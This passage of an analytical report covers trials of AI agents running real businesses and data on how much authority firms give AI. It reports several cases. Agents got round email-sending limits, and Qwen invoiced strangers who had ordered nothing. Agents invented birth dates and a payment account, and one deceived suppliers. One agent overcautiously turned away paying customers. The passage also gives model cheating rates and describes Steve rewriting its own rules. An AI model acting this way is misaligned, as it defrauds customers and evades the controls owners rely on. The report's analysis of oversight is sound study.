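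The human comparison is much less fair than it looks. The human scores come from an online leaderboard, where players could restart a park as often as they liked and share strategies, while GPT-5 usually had only the manual. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues therefore call the human score an upper bound, and it doesn't show how GPT-5 would compare with an ordinary manager in her first week. The first Vending-Bench had a different weakness: it compared models with just one person, whom they soon overtook.

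The theme-park scores are also a year old, and the vending results have improved a great deal since then. Skyfall has a commercial interest in the test because it sells software that simulates a business before acting, which it offers as the remedy for the planning failures the test exposes. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) reports that Skyfall's chief executive, Sam Pasupalak, said the company's own AI succeeded at a theme-park game, but he gave no score.

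### Claude's office shop and a café in Stockholm

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs moved the vending business into a real office with Project Vend, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop at Anthropic in San Francisco. Under its instructions, it owned the business, had to earn a profit by stocking popular products bought from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and answered customers' messages. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and played the part of the wholesalers.

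After about a month, the shop had lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to customers who asked, and told people to pay into an account it had made up. When someone offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, it promised only to keep the request in mind.

Anthropic described a second phase in December 2025. It had switched to newer Claude models, given Claudius better tools for tracking stock and customers, and opened shops in New York and London. Few weeks then ended in a loss. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures, such as making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic had also appointed a second AI as chief executive, but this helped less because that AI approved most requests for lenient treatment.

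People still moved the goods in this phase, and they also caught mistakes. Claudius was ready to sign a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price until an employee pointed out that US law bans trading in onion futures. At *The Wall Street Journal*, which ran its own version of the test, journalists talked the agent into giving stock away, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt. Customers who set out to trick a shopkeeper are harder to deal with than most, but a business on the open internet would meet some of them.

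Andon Labs ran similar machines elsewhere, and by August 2025 it had seven in the offices of AI and related companies, with sales of over $14,000, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents made all the business decisions, including what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use. For a fee, they could ask Andon Labs' staff to help with ordering and restocking. Andon Labs had delegated the decisions to AI but automated little of the physical work, much like the wholesaler whose AI directs a human warehouse crew.

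The company later put an AI agent, apparently one called Mona, in charge of a café in Stockholm, though people still had to make and serve the coffee. According to Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, the agent made 44,000 Swedish kronor (roughly $5,000) in sales, closed deals with other businesses and hosted events. It accepted a loss on one event in exchange for publicity. The sales figure doesn't show whether the café made a profit, because it excludes costs such as rent, ingredients and staff. The publicity may have been a sensible reason to accept the loss or just an excuse, and the number of new customers the event brought in would help show which.

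### Fifteen start-ups in 77 hours

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the agents had to think of a business themselves, rather than run a vending machine with a given product and location. Three models each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business, and all fifteen lost money. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), Andon Labs supplied bank accounts, debit cards, payment services and web hosting. It banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

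| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, turned away paying customers because it applied the 24-hour rule too literally, and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. It also requested human help 21 times, although the test was meant to run without any. Neon needed the least human help, partly because it was less scrupulous and entered made-up birth dates on two sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do.

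Fable came closest to running real businesses. Its five businesses included one that sold energy reports to builders who needed permits and one that printed funeral programmes at short notice. The funeral business took $338 from two customers and lost $503, so it must have spent about $841. Across all five businesses, Fable turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. If it had reached 4% with the same advertising and no extra costs, its revenue would have risen to about $1,640 and its total loss would have fallen from $1,013 to about $70.

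That is close to breaking even, although the losses exclude the cost of running the models. The comparison is also hard on AI, because few human founders make a profit in their first three days, and they would normally have months to find out which advertisements worked. Andon Labs concluded that AI models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. The ranking is weak evidence for either claim, because an agent that did nothing would have lost no money and beaten all three.

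### Invoices to strangers

An earlier trial gave the agents fewer rules. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer, a bank account and an email address, and were told to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. One model was idle for more than 40 hours in a row. Together, the seven sent 2,797 emails, attracted 11 genuine visitors and earned nothing. They spent about $360 of their starting money, and running them cost about $2,800 in fees.

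Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 started a service that audited public software projects. It sent free reports to the projects' owners until its email provider stopped further messages, then bought a subscription to a second provider, which also temporarily blocked it. Qwen then noticed that the payment company Stripe automatically emails invoices to customers, so it sent 50 invoices, for $49 to $599 each and $12,350 in total, to people who had ordered nothing. It considered whether this was too aggressive and decided that an invoice was "a legitimate sales action".

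Bottleneck Labs found out when recipients complained, and its staff stopped the run and cancelled every invoice. They did the same with xAI's Grok 4.5, which had collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses, sent them repeated offers to rewrite their CVs, and then found the same way around its email limit.

Both agents treated the email limit as a technical fault to work around. Many controls a business might put on an agent, such as a spending cap or a maximum order, are also limits on quantity. They work only if the agent can't get the same result another way, or if somebody notices when it does. In this case, strangers noticed because the emails annoyed them. A mistake that cost each person a few cents might have gone on for much longer.

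### Three businesses run by Steve

Skyfall has gone further by buying businesses that already had customers. In July 2026 it planned to spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail company, let AI run it, and double its revenue within six months. People would keep only the legal duties of signing the purchase documents, setting up bank accounts and filing taxes, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). Current law requires a person to perform some of those duties.

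On 9 November, Skyfall AI introduced Steve-001, a network of AI agents that runs three small online businesses. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, one business's monthly revenue has risen by 127.7%, another's is 3% below its level when Skyfall bought it, and Steve has run the third for too short a time to judge. In its press release, Skyfall described the second business's revenue as "stabilized" after five years of decline and didn't mention the 3% drop.

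The 127.7% revenue growth is the best result anyone has reported for an AI-run business, but it is hard to interpret. It covers "the last quarter", while Steve had run the business for "over two months", so some of the growth may have come before Steve took over. Skyfall also gave no dollar amounts. Growth from $1,000 to $2,277 a month would give the same percentage as growth from $100,000 to $227,700, but could come from a few new customers. The business could also have lost money as revenue grew, because heavy advertising can raise sales at a loss, as it did for Fable's funeral programmes.

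The second business may matter more than it seems to, because AI can spread through small businesses without beating human managers, provided that it is cheap and not much worse. Suppose the business had sales of $10,000 a month at purchase and has $9,700 now. If it used to need a manager who cost $4,000 a month, and Steve costs $500, the owner is $3,200 a month better off despite the lower sales.

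People have kept more authority over Steve than the July plan suggested. A human owner sets the goals and approves the most important decisions. Before Steve acts, a program called a policy engine checks the type of decision, the money involved and the effect on customers. It then allows the action, allows it and notifies the owner, asks the owner for approval, or blocks the action. For example, the owner might let Steve issue refunds of up to $30 but require approval for larger ones.

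This arrangement combines several stages of the wholesaler's story in one firm. Steve can have full authority over small refunds while needing permission for a large advertising campaign. The owner can change these limits one setting at a time. If refunds go well at $30, she might raise the limit to $60, and after a year almost nothing might need her approval, even though she never decided to hand over the business. The policy engine also applies rules it has learnt over time, so she needs to check that these haven't changed what Steve can do without her permission.

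### A task that neither agent would take

One of Steve's failures shows how an AI-run business can stop working without any single bad decision. During a routine update to a business's website, an agent responsible for growth had a new version ready and assigned an engineering agent to publish it. The engineering agent sent the job straight back, the growth agent assigned it again, and the two kept passing it between them.

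Neither agent took responsibility for updating the website, and one of them lacked the access to do it. Passing a task to a colleague is often the right thing to do, so each step looked reasonable on its own. In terms of the decision loop, both agents kept choosing and acting, but no agent checked whether the website had changed.

Human colleagues also pass unwelcome jobs back and forth, but after the third or fourth time one of them usually gets annoyed and goes to the manager. Steve's agents had no manager, so Steve changed its own rules to have a coordinating agent review such disputes and decide who does the work.

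The repair is impressive, since the system found a fault in its own organisation and corrected it. But it also gives the coordinating agent authority that no agent had before, so more depends on that agent's judgement. If the coordinating agent assigns a task to an agent without the right access, the update will still fail. Skyfall has designed Steve to change its own code, tests and ways of dividing up work, within limits that the owner sets. An owner who wants to understand how her business makes decisions will therefore have to keep reading about the changes Steve makes.

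This kind of failure does little harm when the task is updating a website, because the old site stays up in the meantime. The same loop could do serious damage if the task were recalling a faulty product.

### Whole pieces of professional work

Running a business also involves research, writing and analysis, and Epoch AI has tested models on such work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six recent models tasks from Epoch's own work and had people grade the results. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two have nearly equal scores at the top of Epoch's index of general capabilities. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

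The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. A score of 82% may therefore overstate how much work they save. If a report leaves out the main finding, the person checking it has to know the subject well enough to notice, and may have to read most of the original material. Checking then takes up much of the time saved.

Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference, like shared blind spots, is a reason to doubt that a model can reliably check another copy of itself.

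The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, covers a wider range of jobs. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. Evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. That figure is a baseline for measuring progress, but the agents tested are now more than a year old, so it is a poor guide to what current agents can do.

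The index measures whether AI can complete a whole project to a standard that a client would accept, which a test of a vending business does not. A vending agent can make a hundred small mistakes and still end the year with a profit, because the gains from its good decisions cover the losses from its bad ones. But a client who ordered an architectural drawing won't accept one with a missing staircase, however good the rest is. Firms may therefore let AI make repeated small decisions, such as setting prices and placing orders, well before they hand over complete projects.

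### Cheating without supervision

An owner who stops approving decisions also needs an agent that stays honest when no one is checking its work. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. The last column of the table applies these rates to an imaginary wholesaler whose AI makes 100,000 decisions a year, assuming that one decision in a hundred offers a similar opportunity to cheat.

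| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Cheating incidents a year at the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 41 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 80 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 509 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 628 |

The last column is an illustration, since nobody knows how often ordinary business presents such opportunities. But the large differences between models matter whatever the true number is. An owner could reduce cheating more by changing models than by having a person review half of the decisions. Eight incidents a year might be fewer than the wholesaler would expect from a dozen employees, but copies of the same AI could repeat a trick at every firm that used them.

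The ranking fits what the models did when they ran businesses. Grok 4.7 deceived both suppliers and rivals on Vending-Bench, and Neon invented birth dates for its start-ups. Astra, which cheated least, also refused to accept terms of service and kept asking people for help. Its honesty may come partly from general caution, which makes an agent safer to leave alone but less useful when nobody is there to answer its questions. An owner in a hurry might not discover the invented birth dates until later, and so might prefer Neon because it is less cautious.

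### A race against human managers

According to the argument that competition removes people from decisions, AI-run firms will take business from firms that people run. None of these trials tests that directly. The vending agents competed only with one another, the start-ups had no human-run equivalents, and Skyfall hasn't reported what similar businesses earned over the same months under human managers. Skyfall's first business might have doubled its revenue under any attentive new owner. Founders often sell small companies because they have lost interest in them, so even modest effort could produce a quick improvement.

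A company could run a fair test by buying a number of similar businesses and randomly assigning each one an AI or a human manager. It would give every business the same budget and compare their profits after wages and computing costs. It would also record every time a person stepped in, because otherwise a business that an engineer had repeatedly rescued could be mistaken for one that AI had run alone.

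The test would need many businesses, because small firms' profits vary so much. If yearly profit growth typically differs by 50 percentage points from one small firm to another, then with ten businesses in each group, AI managers would need an advantage of about 45 points before anyone could be reasonably sure it wasn't luck. Detecting an advantage of 10 points would take about 200 businesses in each group.

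Skyfall plans to spend $2 million on five more start-ups and to publish an anonymous dashboard of the goals, decisions and results of each business it runs. Five more cases would reveal a lot about how AI-run businesses fail, but they would be far too few to measure a modest advantage over human managers. Because the businesses are anonymous, outsiders would also have to trust Skyfall's revenue figures. In a competitive market, however, even a modest advantage could determine which businesses survive. A wholesaler that earned 10% more than its rivals every year could cut its prices until some of them closed, long before any experiment of this size had shown that its AI was the reason.

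## How much work and authority AI has taken over so far

Just over 21% of American firms used AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper summarised by TechInformed. Very few of those firms have cut jobs because of it, and a person is still involved in most of what AI agents do. The clearest changes so far are among programmers and young workers. Programmers increasingly let agents act without approving each step, and employment of young workers in jobs that AI can do has fallen behind that of their peers.

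### Which firms use AI, and what for

The best official figures come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the US Census Bureau conducts every two weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. In late 2025, a little over 20% had expected to be using AI six months later, which was close to the actual share.

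Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". It now asks about AI use in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used AI only to write advertisements could have answered no to the old question but should answer yes to the new one. Around 9% of firms reported using AI under the old question in mid-2025, and about 18% did under the new one at the end of that year (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*).

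Part of that doubling was real growth, since use on the old measure rose 68% in the year to September. At that pace, it would have reached about 12% by December. The new wording would then account for the other six points, which would mean that roughly a third of the firms using AI used it only outside their core operations. This estimate is rough, and the switch to the new question makes it hard to update.

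The share also depends on whether one counts firms or workers.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services, mid-2025 | about 9% |
| Firms using AI in any business function, November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| The same, with firms weighted by employment | 32% |
| Firms whose workers use AI in their tasks, same months | 23% |
| The same, with firms weighted by employment | 41% |
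| People who say they use generative AI for work, November 2025 | about 41% |

Estimates of AI use depend on whether firms are weighted by their number of workers, because most firms are small and large firms use AI more. If one firm with 1,000 workers uses AI and nine firms with ten workers each don't, only 10% of firms use it, but 92% of workers are at a firm that does.

Most of the figures in the table come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of a special set of AI questions in the Census survey. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50% to 60% used AI. But 57% of all firms with AI used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%), and IT (41%). A firm could report using AI for strategy whether AI chose the site of its next warehouse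 or only edited a slide about it, so the 45% does not measure how much authority firms have given to AI.

Two-thirds of the firms with AI used it only to help people with their tasks, and just 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment. Cuts were more common at firms that used AI in more functions or had invested more in integrating it into their operations. After accounting for those two factors, Bonney and colleagues found no significant link between cuts and the number of tasks workers used AI for. This fits the idea that jobs disappear when a firm reorganises around AI rather than when its staff start using a chatbot. But this is only a correlation, and a firm that already planned to shrink might also have invested in AI.

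Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports similar findings from interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. As Anthropic's customers, these companies are probably further along in adopting AI than most firms.

### Handing over a task

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, distinguishes "automation" from "augmentation". In augmentation, the user learns something, gets feedback or works on a task with Claude. In automation, Claude completes the task with little or no input from the user, who might give a single instruction ("translate this document") or ask for a few corrections ("edit this email", then "make it more casual").

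In a sample from November 2025, Anthropic found that augmentation made up just over half of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service. Automation dominated when customers' own software called Claude.

Neither figure measures delegation as defined earlier. If a wholesaler's buyer has Claude translate a supplier's contract and reads the translation before signing, the conversation counts as automated even though she keeps all her authority. Calling Claude from software is closer to delegation, because the software may act on the answer before anyone reads it, but it may also queue the answer for an employee to approve.

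For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, its coding agent, than in its chat and office products. About two-thirds of that difference arose because people delegated more to Claude Code for the same kind of work. For example, when the output was a blog post or article, the median chat or office conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

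The gap was still 0.26 points when both products ran Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's mid-range models. How much people delegate seems to depend more on the product than on the model, so a software update could give AI more authority even if the model doesn't improve.

The same report offers limited evidence about how much management work people give to AI. Managers made up 23% of the roughly 9,700 Claude users in a linked survey, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that managers mostly use Claude for other parts of their work. When it asked what AI would never be able to do, people most often described work that needs judgement and knowledge of the situation, and experienced workers were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people. Regular Claude users aren't typical of all workers, but they probably delegate more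 to AI than most.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on authority, covering late 2025 and early 2026. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. In Feng, McDonald and Zhang's autonomy levels, these users had gone from approvers to something like observers.

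Experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent but do it differently, by stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures don't show how many mistakes these users miss. People who go on to use an agent 750 times may also have trusted it more from the start, in which case experience explains less of the change than it seems to.

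Claude's median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The increase was steady across model releases, which suggests that it came partly from users giving Claude longer jobs. Inside Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic infers that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them.

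Outside Claude Code, Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, looked irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions in the simplest tasks to 67% in highly complex ones, probably in part because people don't want to approve hundreds of small steps. If that pattern holds in business, people will be involved in a smaller share of the steps in a supplier negotiation than in a reorder of bin bags.

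These figures have large gaps. About half the actions were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent, so we can learn little from them about pricing, purchasing or hiring. Claude classified the actions. Anthropic couldn't see whether a person reviewed the work later in the customer's own system, so the 73% could be too low. The figure also includes people who approve everything without reading it, so as a measure of control it could be too high. All the data come from one developer's customers, who may treat agents differently from people who use other models.

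The data are also almost a year old, and AI use is growing fast. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that show coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

### Agents waiting for people

By August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic, a heavy user of the technology, worked six hours for every hour that employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), an article about the study.

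At that rate, a 50-minute session includes 40 minutes of waiting and would take 10 minutes without it. A firm could therefore finish the same work up to five times as fast by removing the person, which is the incentive the competition argument predicts. The gain would often be smaller in practice, because an idle agent costs little and the employee who keeps it waiting may be doing something more valuable.

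People at Anthropic have kept the power to decide, but they can't read all the work they are responsible for. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and the share of their Claude sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, partly because the company has grown. Meeting time rose by 16% even among technical staff who manage nobody, which suggests people are doing more of the coordinating and deciding while agents do more of the coding.

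Junior employees' share of Anthropic's new technical hires also fell, from 27% in early 2025 to 9%. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the report's framing and Anthropic's motives, with the company's stock market listing expected soon. Anthropic does have an interest in showing that its product transforms companies. It is also growing unusually fast and can hire almost any engineer it wants, so it might have moved towards senior staff anyway.

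### Young workers in exposed jobs

The main evidence that AI has affected employment more widely comes from the payroll records of ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses these records to compare workers in occupations that AI could affect a lot, such as software development and customer service, with workers in less exposed occupations. By September 2025, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed jobs, while employment of experienced workers had held steady. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith, 2026) summarises an August 2026 update, in which the gap had widened to 19%.

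A relative gap in employment can be larger than the fall in jobs. Suppose the more exposed and less exposed groups each start with 100 young workers. If the less exposed group grows to 110 and the more exposed group shrinks to 89, the gap is 19%, but the more exposed group has lost only 11% of its jobs. The reported gap came largely from weaker hiring, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), so many of the people affected never had the job.

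Studies have found little evidence that AI has raised unemployment. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) compares recent graduates with older graduates and with young workers who had no college degree, using US household survey data for June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work. Recent graduates' unemployment didn't rise significantly relative to either group, even counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, had also found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude. A June assessment by Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and US employment either.

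These results can all be true. Suppose a fifth of recent graduates would normally work in highly exposed jobs, and 19% of those jobs don't exist. That affects 3.8% of recent graduates. If three-quarters of them find other work, unemployment among recent graduates rises by less than one percentage point, which could easily go undetected in a household survey. The payroll data are better for detecting an early change in a few occupations, and the household data for measuring how many people end up without work.

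### Interest rates, hiring booms and outsourcing

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, in the middle of the steepest rise in US interest rates in decades. The Federal Reserve's main rate went from near zero in early 2022 to above 5% by the middle of 2023. Higher rates discourage firms from spending now for a return later, and that includes hiring trainees. If training someone will bring in an extra $100,000 five years from now, that is worth about $95,000 today at an interest rate of 1%, but only about $78,000 at 5%. An experienced worker brings in money this year, so high rates could reduce junior hiring without affecting senior staff, just as AI might.

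Technology companies had also hired heavily in 2020 and 2021. A programmer who was 23 in 2021 was 27 by 2025 and had left the 22-to-25 group. If her employer had laid nobody off but stopped hiring graduates for those four years, it would have had almost no programmers under 26, and the statistics would look as if something had replaced its young programmers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues address some of this. They control for shocks to each firm, so a general hiring freeze at a bank shouldn't create a gap between its young programmers and its young branch staff, because it would affect both. Their results also hold when they exclude technology firms, which weakens the hiring-boom explanation, and when they exclude jobs that people can do remotely, which weakens the outsourcing explanation. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work, and high interest rates alone wouldn't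 obviously produce that pattern. But rates could still affect junior programmers more than other junior staff at the same firm. AI probably explains part of the 19%, though nobody can yet say how much, and the researchers call the August figures descriptive rather than causal.

Outsourcing may matter more in the latest data. When Fairlie and Wu looked at occupations separately, they found some evidence linking graduates' unemployment in 2026 to how easily people could do the work remotely. If a graduate can do a job remotely, someone abroad can often do it for lower pay.

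### Call centres

Customer service is one of the jobs AI could take over first, and worldwide employment in it is falling. In October 2026, *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, put the number of call centre workers 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The number was down from a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest, but in none of the previous 62, which go back to 2009.

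Revelio compared call centre employment in middle-income countries with other office and administrative work. The two used to move together. After ChatGPT's launch, call centre employment stalled or shrank while other white-collar work kept growing, so a general slump in office jobs can't explain the change. Among call centre workers who moved to other jobs, half went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% reached better-paid roles such as technical support or software.

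The Philippines, one of the largest outsourcing centres, seems to contradict this. Its contact centre and business process firms added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of about 3.7%, to reach 1.68 million, according to the industry's own association. That figure includes other work, such as data processing, as well as call centres. Employment could also rise there while falling worldwide. If an American company closes a call centre with 100 workers and opens one in Manila with 60, the Philippines gains 60 jobs even though the worldwide total falls by 40.

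AI could even encourage companies to move jobs abroad. Fortune (2026) described research finding that an early translation tool on eBay raised international exports by 17.5%, and quoted the economist Emma Harrington, who thinks AI may now be making labour easier to trade in a similar way. If so, some of the jobs that rich countries lose to AI would have moved abroad with its help.

Whether AI cuts jobs also depends on how much extra business it brings in. A 2025 study found that AI assistance helped customer support workers resolve 15% more issues an hour. At that rate, a centre with 115 workers could handle the same calls with 100. But if lower prices brought in 15% more calls, it would still need all 115. The Straits Times reports that proposed US restrictions on offshore call centres could discourage expansion in the Philippines even before they take effect. If Philippine growth stops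 next year, the reason may be these proposals rather than AI.

### From saved time to higher output

AI can save people a lot of time without speeding up the whole process by nearly as much. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes a randomised trial at Procter & Gamble in which individual employees with AI matched teams without it at solving real product problems. But a company still has to test, manufacture and sell whatever its employees come up with.

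Suppose a laboratory used to come up with six hypotheses a month and test five. With AI, it comes up with ten and tests six. It produces 67% more hypotheses but tests only 20% more, so its backlog grows by four a month instead of one.

Economists disagree about whether such gains have reached the economy as a whole. Tawil names Erik Brynjolfsson and Jason Furman among those who argue that AI has begun to affect productivity statistics. Even a clear rise in productivity would not show whether people or machines were making the decisions.

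### The missing data on authority

The evidence is best on adoption and worst on authority.

| Data | What they track | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on professional work | Improvement in AI | Results vary enormously between tests |
| Census surveys | Adoption by firms | They count users, not the amount of work or who decides |
| Anthropic's usage data | Adoption, and authority in coding | One developer, mostly software |
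| Payroll and call centre data | Effects of adoption on jobs | Interest rates, hiring booms and outsourcing also affect them |

Even improvement in AI is hard to measure. Tawil cites two results from around March 2026. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks that take people an average of seven hours, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a professional's 83% of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, the set of freelance projects described earlier, the best system completed 4.17% to the required standard. Both scores are out of date by now, but the wide gap between them shows how much the measurement depends on the test.

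People seem to use AI for less work than it could do. Language models could in theory perform 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, according to an estimate that Anthropic uses. Across occupations, Claude users say AI can do a smaller share of their work than such estimates imply, and Anthropic observes people using Claude for an even smaller share.

There is almost no data on how much authority AI has outside software. A wholesaler that tells the Census Bureau it uses AI in purchasing might let the AI place every order or only ask it for a monthly forecast, and its payroll wouldn't show which. Researchers could learn more by asking companies how large a payment AI can make without approval, whether it can reject a job applicant, and how many of its proposals people overturned last month.

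Approval records are hard to interpret. If a buyer approved all 10,000 of the AI's proposals last year, the AI may have been right every time, or she may have stopped reading them. Her employer could find out by borrowing a method from airport security, which projects images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to check that staff are paying attention. The employer could slip 20 bad orders into a month's proposals and count how many she catches. If she catches 18, she still has real authority over purchasing, but if she catches only two, the AI is making the decisions.

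## Earlier cases of decisions passing to machines

There is little data on how much authority firms give AI, but people have handed business decisions to machines before. Securities trading is the best-documented case. In 1975, people on exchange floors handled most trading in US shares. By 2010, firms whose computers decided when to buy and sell accounted for about half the volume or more. Competition drove much of this shift, which is consistent with the argument about AI-run firms, but so did rule changes. Factories took much longer to switch to electricity, and telephone companies took longer still to replace their operators.

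### How trading left the floor

Until October 2006, people on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange did most of the trading in the shares listed there, which made up nearly 80% of the value of the US stock market. The technology to replace them already existed, since shares listed on Nasdaq, a rival exchange, had traded largely by computer for more than a decade.

A rule had generally prevented electronic exchanges from completing a trade at a worse price than a floor trader was quoting, even if the floor trader took many seconds to respond. In 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, removed this protection for manual quotes, and the New York exchange soon offered fully automated trading. The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) gives figures for the shares listed there before and after the change.

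| | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| New York exchange's share of trading | 79.1% | 25.1% |
| Average time to complete a small order | 10.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Trades per day | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
| Average size of a trade | 724 shares | 268 shares |

The first row shows how much business the exchange lost to competitors. It doesn't show how many trades people still made, because by 2009 the exchange had automated much of its own trading too.

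At 22.1 million trades a day, giving each trade five seconds of human attention would have taken about 4,700 people working without a break for the whole trading day. But the delay would have been a bigger problem than the wages. Suppose a market maker, a firm that constantly offers both to buy and to sell, will buy a share at $20.00 and sell it at $20.01. It earns a cent each time it does both. If bad news cuts the price to $19.95 and an employee needs ten seconds to approve new prices, faster firms will sell to the market maker at $20.00 before then, however good the employee's judgement is. The market maker then loses five cents a share, as much as it earns from five ordinary pairs of trades.

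This applies only to decisions that go out of date in seconds. A pension fund that plans to hold a company's shares for ten years can still have a committee choose them, then use an algorithm to buy them in small orders over an afternoon. People gave up much more control over the timing, price and size of individual orders than over what to own.

In Europe, the market in futures on the Bund, the German government's long-term bond, moved from people to computers in the 1990s. A future is a contract to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. Traders at LIFFE, a London exchange, shouted their orders across a pit, while DTB in Frankfurt had traded electronically since it opened. According to Cantillon and Yin's *How and When Do Markets Tip?* (2007), DTB's market share stayed near 30% from 1992 to 1996 and drew level with LIFFE's by the end of 1997, and DTB had clearly won by mid-July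 1998.

Cantillon and Yin attribute this mainly to rules about access. At first a firm needed an office in Germany to trade on DTB. In 1996 a European directive and a decision by US regulators let firms trade on DTB from abroad, which was easy on an electronic exchange but impossible in a trading pit. Most of DTB's new members had not belonged to LIFFE, so DTB grew more by attracting newcomers than by converting floor traders. Patel expects fully automated firms to win in a similar way, by outgrowing firms with human managers.

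The last stage was fast partly because traders want to be where other traders are. A wholesaler's customers have no such reason to use the same supplier, so most industries probably wouldn't pass to AI as quickly.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published their findings that September. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces their summary.

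Prices were already falling that day because of worries about Greek debt. A mutual fund company, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed, wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures that track the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that took account of price and time. This time it set an algorithm to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

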